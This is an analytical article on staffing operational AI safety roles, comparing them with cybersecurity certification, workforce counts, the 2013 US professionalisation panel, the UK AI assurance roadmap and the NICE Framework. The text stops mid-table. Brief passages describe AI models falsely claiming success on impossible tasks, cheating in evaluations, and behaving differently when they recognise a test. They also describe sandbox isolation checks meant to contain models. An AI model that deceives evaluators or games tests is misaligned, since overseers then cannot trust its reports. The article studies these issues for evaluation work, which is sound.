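# Operational AI safety jobs and what cybersecurity's workforce experience offers them

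## Which AI safety jobs resemble security jobs

AI safety aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended behaviour. The field began as research, but over the past few years developers, governments and independent organisations have also started employing people to test models before release, attack them, investigate what goes wrong and check developers' claims. Cybersecurity, the protection of computer systems and data against attack, has employed people for comparable tasks for decades, and has developed certificates, skill lists and special hiring schemes to find them. How much of this would work for AI safety depends on the job.

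Five AI safety roles have a fairly close relative in security.

| Role | What the person does in a working week | Nearest security job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator | Builds and runs structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, reads the transcripts and writes up the scores. | Security tester |
| Red-teamer | Tries, with permission, to make a model or its safeguards fail, and reports each weakness so that engineers can fix it. | Penetration tester |
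| Institute tester | Does both for a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and briefs officials on the results. | Tester at a government security agency |
| Incident responder | Watches for harmful or unauthorised events, contains them, reconstructs them from logs and reports them. | Incident responder |
| Auditor | Checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using records that outsiders cannot see. | Security auditor |

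There is little evidence on the mix of vacancies. The operator of one AI safety jobs tracker, compiled from the career pages of laboratories, think tanks and research groups, reports that jobs in evaluations, red-teaming and "preparedness" (comparing a model's abilities with a developer's risk thresholds) are growing fast. Employers want people who can build tests for concrete questions, such as whether a model helps with dangerous tasks or what it does with access to a command line. The operator gives no counts and admits to trouble classifying borderline jobs, so the reported growth is more believable than any estimate of these jobs' share would be. A separate analysis found that nearly half of the AI-laboratory positions on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, required information security skills. This is a sign of real overlap, though some of those jobs presumably exist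 to protect the laboratories' own systems.

### What fits into written instructions

An operational role is a job whose tasks, methods and standard of success an employer can largely write down before the work starts. Research judgment means deciding what to measure, whether a method measures it and what a surprising result means when no agreed procedure answers these questions. Most jobs combine operational tasks with research judgment, so it helps to sort tasks rather than job titles. A task is operational if two trained people, given the same written instructions, could do it and reach the same result.

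The job of checking that a test environment is isolated passes this test. Evaluators run risky models in a sandbox, a closed set of machines that the model should have no way out of, and somebody has to confirm the isolation beforehand. The instructions might be to try to reach a list of outside addresses from inside the sandbox, try to look up an outside domain name, search the machine for passwords and keys that work elsewhere, compare the firewall's rules with the approved copy, and record every result. Two competent engineers following these instructions should get the same results. If they don't, one of them has made a mistake that a third can find.

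Deciding whether a test detects deception does not resemble a security job. Suppose an evaluator sets a model a task it cannot finish, tells it that only finished work scores well, and counts how often it claims success. Two people could run this test, get the same count, and still disagree about what it means. A model that falsely claims success may have noticed its failure and concealed it, or it may have lost track of what it had done. If the count is low, the model may be honest, or it may have recognised the test and behaved accordingly. Researchers have partial checks for each of these explanations but no accepted procedure for choosing between them.

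The test checks the instructions for reliability (whether repeated measurements agree), not validity (whether they measure the right thing). Two engineers can get identical results from a checklist that leaves out the one route open to an attacker, so someone with judgment still has to write the checklist. How a task is classified can also change. Once a field agrees on a procedure, a trained newcomer can do work that used to take an expert.

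### Certification, accreditation, registration and surge hiring

Security has four main tools for staffing this sort of work besides competency frameworks, which are published lists of tasks and skills. The best known of these frameworks is the US government's NICE Framework.

Certification is an organisation's formal statement that a person or process has met a set standard. The usual example is the CISSP, a general security credential from ISC2, a non-profit membership organisation. ISC2 (2025) reports more than 265,000 certified members and associates. It awarded the first CISSPs before it had an exam. Ira Winkler, an early member, told Bradbury (2024), in *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros*, that there was no test when he received his.

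Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to test, inspect, audit or certify. CREST, an industry body, accredits companies that sell penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's systems. Registration is entry on an official or professional list, with or without a test of competence. The UK Cyber Security Council keeps a register of practitioners who hold its professional titles. Surge hiring uses special rules to bring in many specialists quickly, for a crisis or to start a new body. In 2021, for example, the US Department of Homeland Security opened a scheme to hire and pay security specialists outside the ordinary civil-service system.

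Certification and accreditation need a written standard, while registration and surge hiring can work without one if the people hiring can recognise a good candidate on their own.

Certifying bodies say they can test judgment. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, announced an entry-level certificate in December 2026 that it says confirms practical judgment as well as memorised knowledge. The judgment it describes is choosing and justifying suitable controls for a given risk and business setting. This is a choice among known remedies, which is much easier to test than the ability to judge whether a new measurement measures anything.

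### Counting the two workforces

The latest published count of people in AI safety, an informal one from 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. The comparable figure for 2022 was 400, which implies growth of roughly 40% a year. The count is based on a list of organisations and an estimate of the staff at each, made partly with web searches and an AI research tool. It is probably low because it leaves out people who split their time between safety and other AI work. In spring 2026, people who follow the field's hiring were still asking for a reliable newer number.

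Cybersecurity is thousands of times larger. ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) put the active global workforce at 5.5 million. Beside that figure ISC2 published a much more famous one, the "workforce gap", which Government Technology quoted for 2024 as 4,763,963 people, 19% more than in 2023. In its account of the method, ISC2 (2024) defined the gap as

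gap = (total demand over the next 12 months − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

Suppose a hypothetical country has 100,000 security workers and its employers would like to have 130,000 a year from now. If 12,000 people join the field that year and 5,000 leave, the net gain is 7,000 and the gap is 23,000. For the United States, ISC2 combined survey answers with official business statistics, third-party estimates and the trend from earlier years. It then used the US result as the baseline for other countries, most of which had no reliable third-party estimates.

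ISC2 counted China and India in the workforce gap but left them out of the workforce total because it lacked reliable sources. Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need* reported that the workforce had to grow by 87%. That percentage comes from dividing a shortage that includes China and India by a workforce that excludes them, so it overstates the growth required even if both numbers are right.

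The more serious objection concerns "demand", which here means the number of people organisations would like to employ, whether or not they have the money. ISC2 (2024) warned in a note to its European findings that the gap is not an estimate of open positions, but many readers took it for one. Winkler accused ISC2 of "pushing a false narrative of a plentiful job market" while laid-off colleagues searched for six months or more. Jonathan Care, an industry analyst, told Bradbury that the figure encourages people to infer that more ISC2 certificates would solve the problem. ISC2 earns part of its income from certificates, so the suspicion is fair, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. ISC2's Andy Woolnaugh answered that other organisations already count vacancies and that ISC2 wanted to "keep the conversation on growth". A security executive in the same article thought both sides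 had a point, because every measurement at his company showed too few people, but the company had no funding or intention to hire more.

Other estimates of the shortage are no more reliable. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, compared four estimates of the global shortage, all between 2.8 and 4.8 million, and concluded that nobody knows the true number. Schneier, in *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage*, wrote that the 3.5 million vacancies claimed by another firm, Cybersecurity Ventures, had never made sense to him. Ben Rothke, in *The big lie of millions of information security jobs*, blames the lack of statistically verifiable data.

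The best attempt to count the US cybersecurity workforce came from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Its *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) used federal statistics rather than ISC2's estimates, because ISC2 relies on non-public data and methods. NCSES's contractors estimated the workforce at between 164,000 and 3,492,000. This twentyfold range comes from differences between data sources and, above all, from differences in what counts as a cybersecurity job. That the field still has no settled headcount after decades of hiring is a reason not to worry much about the roughness of the AI safety figure, and to be wary of any future claim of an "AI safety talent gap".

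ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) no longer included an estimate of the gap, explaining that respondents now ranked a lack of skills above a lack of people. The slides for NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a July webinar from the US standards agency, show the figures ISC2 presents instead. The share of respondents reporting staff shortages fell from 68% in 2024 to 63% in 2025, while the share with critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% to 59%. As of early December 2026, no newer edition of the study seems to have appeared.

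Actual hiring has meanwhile fallen. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) reported that US employers posted 235,786 cybersecurity jobs from January through September 2026, the lowest total for those months in four years of tracking by the staffing firm CyberSN. That was 26% below 2025, an unusually strong year, but only about 4% below 2024. Postings for penetration testers, whose work most resembles AI red-teaming, fell by nearly half. Governance, risk and compliance, which includes jobs similar to AI auditing, rose from 9.4% of postings in 2023 to 14.8%. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled to about 2,400, twice the counted size of the whole AI safety field.

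### Why more certified people may not be the answer

Large parts of AI safety are preparadigmatic, meaning that people in the field do not yet agree on its basic problems, methods or tests of success. The deception example shows why this matters for staffing. A certificate lets an employer assume that its holder meets a written standard. If nobody can yet write a good standard, certifying more people means that more people apply the same doubtful method and have a professional stake in defending it. Standards also become outdated, which concerned the US panel that considered professionalising cybersecurity in 2013.

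Even courses in AI security, a neighbouring and better-defined subject, have trouble keeping up with AI. The educators who wrote a US government-backed AI security curriculum told the NIST webinar that they had six months for a process that can take years to mature, and that AI was evolving faster than their development cycle. Colleges that adopt such a programme must show every five years that their courses still match it, but most of the models that evaluators now test did not exist five years ago.

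AI safety does not obviously lack newcomers either. One survey of the field's talent programmes projects that research fellowships, many of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants, will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice the number of people in the 2025 count. Employers say they lack senior people who can supervise the fellows and work without supervision themselves. NCSES describes something similar in US cybersecurity. Degrees and certificates in the core security subject rose by 271% between 2012 and 2022, but interviewees complained that there were few entry-level openings and that job adverts required prior experience. The NCSES report suggests that the country may have enough new workers but lack clear routes into the work.

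Tasks that pass the same-instructions test are also natural candidates for automation, which is another reason for caution. In a 2026 ISC2 poll reported in the same webinar slides, 56% of security professionals said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles over the past year, and 12% said it had increased it. These are impressions, and the SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) found that only 16% of organisations had actually cut headcount because of AI. But where roles had changed, security analysts and incident responders were among those most often reduced, and people used to acquire judgment in those jobs.

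Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026) reports that certificates are gaining weight in hiring, audits and client requirements, although employers rank technical capability first. This finding comes from a survey by SANS, which sells training and certificates. Certifying bodies are also moving towards AI. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that ISC2 had formed a coalition to map careers in AI security. This shift could be quite useful for tasks like the sandbox check, because experienced researchers are scarce and every isolation check that a trained technician can do reliably gives one of them time for questions that no checklist covers.

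## Two decisions on whether to certify: US cybersecurity in 2013 and UK AI assurance in 2025

Two governments have had to decide whether a young technical field was ready for professional standards. In 2013 a panel advising the US government recommended against treating cybersecurity as one profession. In 2025 the UK government decided to build a profession in AI assurance, the work of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and behave as intended. The US panel's criteria can be applied to almost any occupation, including the five AI safety roles.

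### The US panel's criteria

The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the 2013 study to find out whether cybersecurity was ready to become a profession, which jobs this should cover, and whether the federal government should lead the effort alone. The National Research Council, which then carried out studies for the US National Academies, appointed a committee of eight led by Diana Burley and Seymour Goodman. The committee held three workshops with employers, educators, students and practitioners, and heard "almost every imaginable point of view", according to the preface of its report, *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013). Staff from the certifying bodies CompTIA, GIAC and ISC2 also took part.

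The panel counted six mechanisms of professionalisation: an exam, a course of study, a period of supervised practice, continuing education, a government licence, and an enforced code of ethics. A field can adopt some of these without the rest, so a proposal to professionalise might mean anything from a voluntary test to a ban on unlicensed work.

For the field as a whole, the panel's answer was no. Cybersecurity was too broad and diverse to count as a single occupation, and it was changing too fast to risk the rigidity of professional status. The panel also thought that individual job roles were too small a unit. It wanted decisions made occupation by occupation, and in the National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, the report's closing chapter, it recommended professionalising an occupation only under these conditions:

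1. The occupation has well-defined characteristics:
   - stable knowledge and skill requirements, meaning a common body of knowledge that lets others judge a practitioner to a generally agreed standard;
   - stable roles and responsibilities, with boundaries that separate the occupation from others;
   - well-defined career ladders that connect to the exams, licences or other mechanisms in question;
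   - agreed ethical standards to which the profession will hold its members.
2. There is credible evidence of deficiencies in the occupation's workforce, such as poor skills, doubts about the legitimacy of practitioners, or concerns about accountability.
3. The benefits of professionalising outweigh the costs.

An occupation does not need all four characteristics under the first condition, but the more it has, the more ready it is. A fast-changing occupation can still count as "stable" if it has a core of knowledge that stays the same.

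The second condition requires anyone who proposes a certificate or licence to name each deficiency separately and argue convincingly that the proposed mechanism would remedy it. Showing that the work is important or that employers are unhappy is not enough. AI safety employers, for example, complain of a lack of senior people, and an exam for beginners would not supply them.

For the third condition, the panel asked three questions about drawbacks. One was whether the benefits outweigh losing the people whom new barriers keep out. A qualification can attract newcomers by making a career visible, but earning it takes time and money, and it can drive out people who moved into security from general IT and now have to requalify. Another was whether the extra information about a candidate is worth the risk of false certainty. Some of the best security workers taught themselves, and an employer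 who relies too heavily on certificates will never interview them.

The last question was about obsolescence and ossification. A standard is obsolete if its knowledge is out of date by the time people agree on it, and it ossifies a field if people stop learning once they pass the exam. The panel suggested testing fundamental concepts, splitting the field into narrower specialties, updating exams faster and making certificate holders requalify periodically. These measures help when the fundamentals are known, but they help much less with a job like testing for deception, where researchers still disagree about them.

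### The one occupation that was ready

The panel found a compelling and widely accepted argument for professionalisation in only one case, digital forensics for use in court. Law and procedure define the work fairly narrowly, the expertise is also narrow, and the right mechanism was clearly certification with periodic renewal as accepted techniques change.

Employers disagreed even here. *Approaches to Professionalization*, another chapter of the National Academies' report, describes two federal organisations with opposite policies. One wanted all its forensic experts certified so that courts would find them more credible. The other discouraged certification because a capable expert might fail an exam, and someone could then use the failure to attack the expert's testimony. Both organisations were thinking mainly about how a certificate looks to outsiders who cannot judge the work directly,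 and AI auditors will have a similar audience.

The panel thought it too early to license cybersecurity workers, at least broadly. Nobody could vouch for the security of software the way a licensed civil engineer can say, with some certainty, that a bridge will stand under stated conditions. In the executive summary of the National Research Council report, the panel also suggested that encouraging professional mechanisms might work better than requiring them, because this would restrict the supply of workers less in the short term.

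### How the certifying bodies and their critics responded

Ernest McDuffie, who led the federal cybersecurity education programme behind the NICE Framework, said in Nextgov's *Feds Already Knew It's Too Soon for Cyber Workforce Standards* (2013) that the programme's leaders already thought licensing premature. CompTIA, which sells some of the most common entry-level security certificates, praised the panel for consulting widely and reprinted its recommendation and seven conclusions. CompTIA had little reason to object, because the panel had left voluntary certificates alone and said that employers who found them helpful could insist on them.

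The industry had fought much harder against an earlier proposal. In 2010 two former federal officials, Karen Evans and Frank Reeder, called for more rigorous credentials in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They thought the existing certificates created "a dangerously false sense of security". ExecutiveGov reported that they wanted a non-profit board with members from business, universities and government.

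(ISC)2 responded by surveying 700 security professionals. It asked whether a "government-run Board of Examiners" would close the gap between certificates and the skills workplaces needed, and 69% said no, Kubota reported for Federal News Network. Evans and Reeder had proposed a slightly different board, if ExecutiveGov's description is right. Hord Tipton, (ISC)2's executive director, told Infosecurity Magazine that certifying bodies considered their existing programmes adequate to close the federal skills gap.

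According to Dark Reading's *(ISC)2 Delivers Recommendations For Solving The U.S. Government Cyber Security Skills Gap*, (ISC)2 urged every federal agency to copy the Defense Department's rule that security staff must hold approved certificates, so it did not object to compulsory certification itself. Because (ISC)2 sells certificates, it could be expected to favour such a rule and oppose a rival examiner.

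Reeder, who had spoken at one of the 2013 panel's workshops and reviewed a draft of its report, published a rebuttal in FedTech, *The Case for Professionalizing Cybersecurity* (2014). He wrote that people could have made similar arguments against professionalising medicine in the first quarter of the twentieth century, and that waiting for security to stabilise was dangerous.

The panel had also used medicine as an example, pointing out that a century after the Flexner report of 1910, which led to reforms in US medical schools, the profession was still debating how to train doctors. Reeder's practical advice is more persuasive than his analogy. He listed steps organisations could take at once, including a set of 20 basic security controls, which he compared to washing your hands in flu season. An examiner in 2014 could have tested whether someone knew how to apply those controls, however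 quickly attackers were changing their methods. The panel's first condition allows for this, since it requires only a stable core. The disagreement between Reeder and the panel was about whether that core was already large enough to build a profession on.

### What the Pentagon and the UK did anyway

The US Defense Department had been requiring certificates for years before the panel met. Its Directive 8570 covered staff who perform "information assurance" (roughly, protecting data and systems). The manual that implemented the directive sorted their jobs by type and level and listed several acceptable certificates for each, with the CISSP among those for senior posts. The National Academies simplified this rule when it summarised the directive as requiring a CISSP of such staff. The panel worried about the effect of requirements like this on the supply of workers, since a contractor's employee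 without an approved certificate could be unable to take up a post whatever their experience.

The department was already reconsidering these requirements in 2013. The successor policy, Directive 8140, and its 2023 manual tie the requirements to specific work roles. People no longer need a certificate to meet the basic requirement, since education or training also counts, but they must now show on the job that they can do the work. An AI developer or institute could copy this arrangement fairly easily if it has experienced staff who can judge a newcomer's work.

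The UK instead set up a professional body, the UK Cyber Security Council. The council wrote a common standard of competence and commitment, defined a set of specialisms, and awards titles that rise from Associate to Chartered. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents this as a model that helps employers recognise good professionals and find specialists. Most security work in Britain does not require one of these titles.

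### Whether certificate holders do better work

The National Academies distinguished certificates from certifications. A certificate shows that someone learned the content of a course, and it never expires. A certification is based on a study of what predicts success in a job, must be renewed, and can be withdrawn. By that definition, a certifying body should have some evidence that its exam measures something useful at work.

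The panel had very little evidence of this kind. It had been asked to look at performance-based measures, but it left performance assessment out of the report because nobody at the workshops had discussed it. Participants instead described personal experiences. Some said that certificates had advanced their careers, while a few left them off their CVs because they expected some employers to think less of them. Several said the CISSP was a useful sign of a minimum level of knowledge, and others knew very highly qualified applicants who had no certificate. The (ISC)2 survey does not provide such evidence either, since it collected opinions of a policy.

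A convincing test would give certified and uncertified people with similar experience the same simulated break-in to investigate, and have judges score their reports without knowing who held a certificate. Simply comparing the two groups at work would mislead, because ambitious people may be more likely to take exams and employers may give certified staff different jobs. In AI safety, before selling any certificates, a certifying body could run a similar trial on the sandbox check by planting faults in a test environment and counting how many each group found.

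Based on the panel's evidence, an employer can safely conclude from a security certificate only that the holder once had a minimum level of knowledge. This may still be useful to a small organisation with nobody who can interview a specialist. It is much less useful to an AI laboratory or safety institute, whose staff can give a candidate a realistic task and look at the result.

### The three options in the UK roadmap

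The UK government was trying to help buyers of AI assurance, who could not easily tell good services from bad ones. It estimated that the country's sector employed 12,500 people and was worth just over £1 billion in 2024. Some certificates in AI assurance existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Technical standards were still developing.

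The sector is more than eleven times as large as the whole AI safety field on the 2025 count, so most people in it presumably don't test frontier models but do other work, such as checking recruitment software for bias or reviewing a company's data practices. The roadmap therefore applies most directly to auditors, and less to evaluators or red-teamers.

Officials compared three ways of giving customers a sign of quality.

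| Who or what gets the mark | Attraction | Obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, through certification or registration | Firms can show clients that their staff have suitable skills, and newcomers get a recognised route into the work. | The supporting courses and qualifications are immature, and the boundaries of the profession are hard to draw. |
| Processes, such as a bias audit or a performance test | Clients know what they are buying, and international standards make it easier to sell abroad. | Good practice is still emerging, services are often bespoke, and certification can be slow and expensive. |
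| Firms, through accreditation | Accredited firms gain credibility and are easier to find. | Few suitable standards exist, and firms offer very different services. |

They concluded that certifying or registering people had the greatest potential in the near term, and that the market was still too immature to get the full benefit of the other two. They also saw growing demand for professional recognition, such as a call for registration from BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Process certification had a discouraging precedent in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products and systems. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed away because of the cost.

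One of the government's objections to certifying processes, that it would imply a consensus "where it does not exist", also counts against certifying people. If experts have not agreed how to test a model for a given risk, an examiner cannot mark a candidate's answer to a question about it, and certifying the candidate would imply the same false consensus. Certifying people has an advantage only for things that don't depend on an agreed method, such as independence, handling confidential material, or knowledge of the law.

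The government partly avoided this problem by planning to introduce certification or registration only after a voluntary code of ethics, a competency framework and a map of the information that assurance firms need from their clients. A code can require auditors to disclose who pays them and what they could not check, even before people agree on how to measure anything. The government also wrote that it "may be premature" to set up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately, so its view on compulsion was much the same as the US panel's.

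### Why auditing comes first

The government suggested auditing as the likely first specialism for certification because it is relatively mature and matters most for independent checks. Research for the government with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that every kind of AI auditor needs to understand risks and mitigations, regulation and ethics, and the sector where a system operates. People who audit governance also need leadership and strategic skills, while technical auditors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Even so, firms mostly trained their auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use, and there was no clear and accessible route into the job.

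An exam could cover a good part of this, but it would be least suited to testing a technical auditor's judgment of whether a developer's safety tests measured what the developer claims. An auditor can confirm from logs that a company ran every test in its published procedure without being able to tell whether the tests were any good.

Qualifications also cannot give auditors the information they need. Assurance firms told the government that they struggle to get it because clients worry about commercial secrets and security or do not understand what auditors have to see. A code of conduct on confidentiality might reassure some clients, but a highly qualified auditor who sees only the documents a developer chooses to share cannot do much more than an unqualified one. Under the US panel's second condition, poor access would be a separate deficiency that needs its own remedy.

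### What the consortium has produced

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to carry out the plan. BCS leads it, and its initial term is one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names eight founding members: BCS, UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. None is an AI developer, but companies are represented through an advisory group led by techUK, a trade association.

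BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out the consortium's first-year targets. They include the code of ethics, the competency framework, the requirements on access to information, a process for registration, and recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. The choice between certification and registration is still open, so a listed practitioner may not have to pass a test.

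The consortium does not seem to have finished any of these yet. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the week of the launch, listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a September meeting, still listed it, although the organisers planned to test an "emerging" framework against practitioners' experience. In December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* described the consortium as still "driving work on the profession" and mentioned no completed code or framework. Six months is not long for this sort of work, so the delay is weak evidence about whether it will succeed.

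The National Physical Laboratory has opened a Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to give assurance a firmer scientific basis. The centre may contribute more to a future exam than the competency framework will, because a framework can list "selects appropriate tests" as a skill, but research is needed to find out which tests are appropriate.

BCS has an interest in certification because it already offers a certificate in ethical AI development, and its policy recommendations would require AI practitioners to register professionally, ideally with Chartered status. BCS also says its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap it is now helping to carry out. O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, was again calling for the industry to professionalise in September 2026. ISC2 was in a similar position, as it publicised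 a workforce gap and sold certificates. The other members may restrain BCS, particularly the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that sells no certificates.

### What the existing AI certificates test

Other organisations have introduced credentials without waiting for the consortium. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, noted that the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) had released an AI governance certification and that an association of algorithmic auditors had started a certificate programme. They expected more competitors and worried that these would compete on price and speed at the expense of quality. They proposed that governments set a minimum standard for training and credentials.

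ISACA joined them in 2025 with its Advanced in AI Audit credential, which is for people who hold an established audit qualification. Its exam and the IAPP's are both multiple choice. ISACA's covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. The IAPP's covers the basics of AI, the relevant laws and standards, and the governance of development and deployment.

Questions of this kind can show whether someone knows what a standard requires, what records to ask for and which control suits a familiar risk. They are a reasonable first filter for people who will check whether a developer followed its own written procedures. ISACA also requires an earlier audit qualification, which strengthens the filter because holders should already know how to collect evidence and stay independent of a client.

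A multiple-choice exam does not show whether the candidate can run an evaluation, read several hundred transcripts and notice that the model found a way to cheat. Practical exams are possible. Some red-team certificates in security require candidates to break into a practice network, which gives the examiner a clear result because the candidate either gets in or doesn't. But Faveri and colleagues pointed out that AI auditing often lacks such a clear result. Nobody has settled whether an AI system should need 50%, 80% or 81% on some measure to pass an audit, or in many cases which measure to use.

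### Would the US panel have approved the UK plan?

In September 2025, AI auditing did not fully have any of the four characteristics in the panel's first condition. The government said it was unclear what combination of skills assurance workers needed, the scope of the profession was hard to define, and there was no clear route into auditing. The code of ethics did not exist yet.

The UK plan does better on the second condition, because customers' inability to tell whether an auditor is competent is a real problem of legitimacy. A professional title might solve it, depending on what people must do to earn the title. The plan does best on the third condition, at least for now, because a voluntary code excludes almost nobody and the panel had suggested encouraging such measures before requiring them.

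The two governments also wanted different things. The US panel was thinking about employers who could not find enough capable people, so it worried about barriers to entry. The UK government wanted customers to trust AI assurance and buy more of it, and forecast that the sector could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. (That figure is doubtful: in the consortium's launch announcement, which repeats it, techUK's director of technology speaks of six-fold growth over the next decade, which would come to about £6 billion.) A professional title can serve the UK government's purpose without measuring competence very well, as long as buyers believe in it.

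Evans and Reeder complained about this in 2010, and it would be more serious in AI safety than in most consumer markets. An airline passenger or government minister who hears that a certified auditor has approved a model cannot check the audit. The consortium can still avoid this problem by delaying the exam until there is something dependable to test. It can easily revise a code of ethics or a list of skills, but withdrawing an exam is much harder once thousands of people have paid for it and put the letters after their names.

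## The NICE Framework and its AI security competency area

The UK consortium is still working on a competency framework for AI assurance, but the US has had one for cybersecurity since 2017. The Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, usually called the NICE Framework after the NIST programme that maintains it, has included a list of knowledge and skills for AI security since December 2025. It is an obvious template for describing what an AI safety evaluator does, though its format suits running a test much better than deciding what the test should measure.

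### Tasks, knowledge and skills

The framework consists of short statements. Task statements describe the work, while knowledge and skill statements describe what someone needs to know or be able to do to complete it (NIST, 2025). A work role, such as Incident Response, combines tasks with the knowledge and skills they require. Each work role belongs to one of five categories, such as Investigation or Protection and Defense. A competency area is a cluster of knowledge and skill statements on one subject, such as cryptography. It describes a learner rather than a job, so it contains no tasks, and people in many work roles may need it.

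NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released in April, brought the framework to 962 tasks, 693 knowledge statements and 556 skills. The Incident Response role uses 29 of the tasks, 54 of the knowledge statements and 23 of the skills, according to *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, the University of the Philippines' guide to the framework's defensive roles. Two of the role's tasks appear below, paired with knowledge and skill statements that also come from the framework. The pairings are illustrative because, although NIST has linked tasks to particular knowledge and skills in some roles, the guide gives no such links for this one.

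| Task | Knowledge | Skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perform forensically sound image collection | Incident response tools and techniques | Collecting digital evidence; preserving digital evidence integrity |
| Determine the scope, urgency, and impact of cyber defense incidents | Cyber intrusion activity phases; business continuity and disaster recovery policies and procedures | Performing log file analysis; performing damage assessments |

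An image is an exact copy of a disk, so two correct images of the same disk have the same digital fingerprint, and a trainer can check a technician's work almost immediately. Determining urgency requires more judgment, and two experienced responders might disagree about whether to disconnect a hospital's server at once. But they would look at much the same evidence, and investigators often learn later how far the attacker got. Responders can learn from this feedback, and examiners can build realistic exercises from old cases. Evaluators of AI models get much less feedback, because they may never find out whether a model could have done something it failed to do in the test.

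### How the AI Security description changed

NIST created the AI Security competency area, numbered NF-COM-002, in March 2024. At first it had only a title and a description, which CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reproduces on its web page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security*. Learners were expected to be able to secure AI against cyberattacks, keep it adequately contained, and "mitigate the threat AI presents where it or its users have malicious intent". Securing AI against attack is ordinary security work applied to a new kind of software. The rest of the description covers harm from AI, including harm from an AI system that itself has malicious intent, which is close to what many AI safety researchers worry about.

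NIST published a draft list of statements for comment in June 2025, in *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment* (2025), and released the final list that December with *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025). The final list has 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote 38 of the 90 for this list and took the other 52 from the existing framework, so much of the list is presumably general security knowledge.

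NIST also replaced the description. The learner should now understand AI systems and use them securely, in a way that "maximizes AI's benefits while minimizing potential negative risks". This sounds more like a careful user of AI than someone guarding against it. The phrase "negative risks" could include dangerous behaviour by a model, and the statements may still cover containment. But a college would no longer learn from the description that containment matters.

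The competency area has not changed since. The summary for version 2.2.0 mentions an update to AI Security, but the sentence is identical to one in the previous summary, and NIST's *Change Logs* list updates only to the cryptography and secure software development areas. Version 2.2.0 was still current in July 2026.

NIST has said it will also add AI statements to work roles. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, from mid-2025, describes three groups. One covers AI's implications for an organisation's strategy and workforce, including legal questions. "Security of AI" covers protecting AI systems and countering the cyberthreats they present, and "security through AI" covers using AI for security work such as spotting unusual network traffic. The next two releases added or rewrote roles in cybercrime investigation and supply chain risk, but none in testing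 AI.

### The Pentagon's AI tester

The US Defense Department's own cyber workforce framework, which NIST used as a source for AI Security, includes the role of *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*. That role's description is probably the closest official match to a safety evaluator's job. The table sorts the most relevant parts of both frameworks by whether they are about protecting AI from attackers or about harm from the AI.

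| Source | Protecting AI from attackers | Harm the AI or its users may cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security description until December 2025 | Secure AI against cyberattacks | Contain AI; counter the threat when it or its users are malicious |
| AI Security description since then | Use AI systems securely | Minimise negative risks |
| NIST's plan for work roles | Secure AI against cyberattacks | Counter cyberthreats from AI, including malicious use |
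| Defense Department AI tester | Test AI tools against adversarial attacks; know AI's security vulnerabilities | Choose methods and metrics for measuring AI risks; know the possible effects of blind spots; identify rare but serious risks in training data |

Most of the tester's 24 core tasks belong in neither column. They include writing test plans, recording data, and checking that a system meets its specifications and works as intended. This focus makes sense for a department that buys AI systems. If it orders software to recognise vehicles in photographs, it can specify how often the software should be right, and the tester can check whether the software meets that standard.

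An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities has no such specification. The developer did not intend the model to help people make nerve agents, for example, and the model may not show that ability when asked. A safety evaluator therefore needs two things that the Defense Department's role does not mention. One is elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or extra training to draw out everything a model can do. The other is a way to deal with models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

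A related role, DoD's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*, comes a little closer. Its tasks include reassessing risk when someone detects emergent behaviours, meaning behaviours that nobody designed, but a safety evaluator's job is mostly to detect them.

### Statements for a dangerous-capability evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help a person with basic training make a dangerous pathogen. The evaluators write 40 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, put them to the model and report the result. The following illustrative statements for this job imitate the style of the NICE Framework but do not come from it or any other official list.

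| Task | Knowledge | Skill | Is there an agreed procedure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
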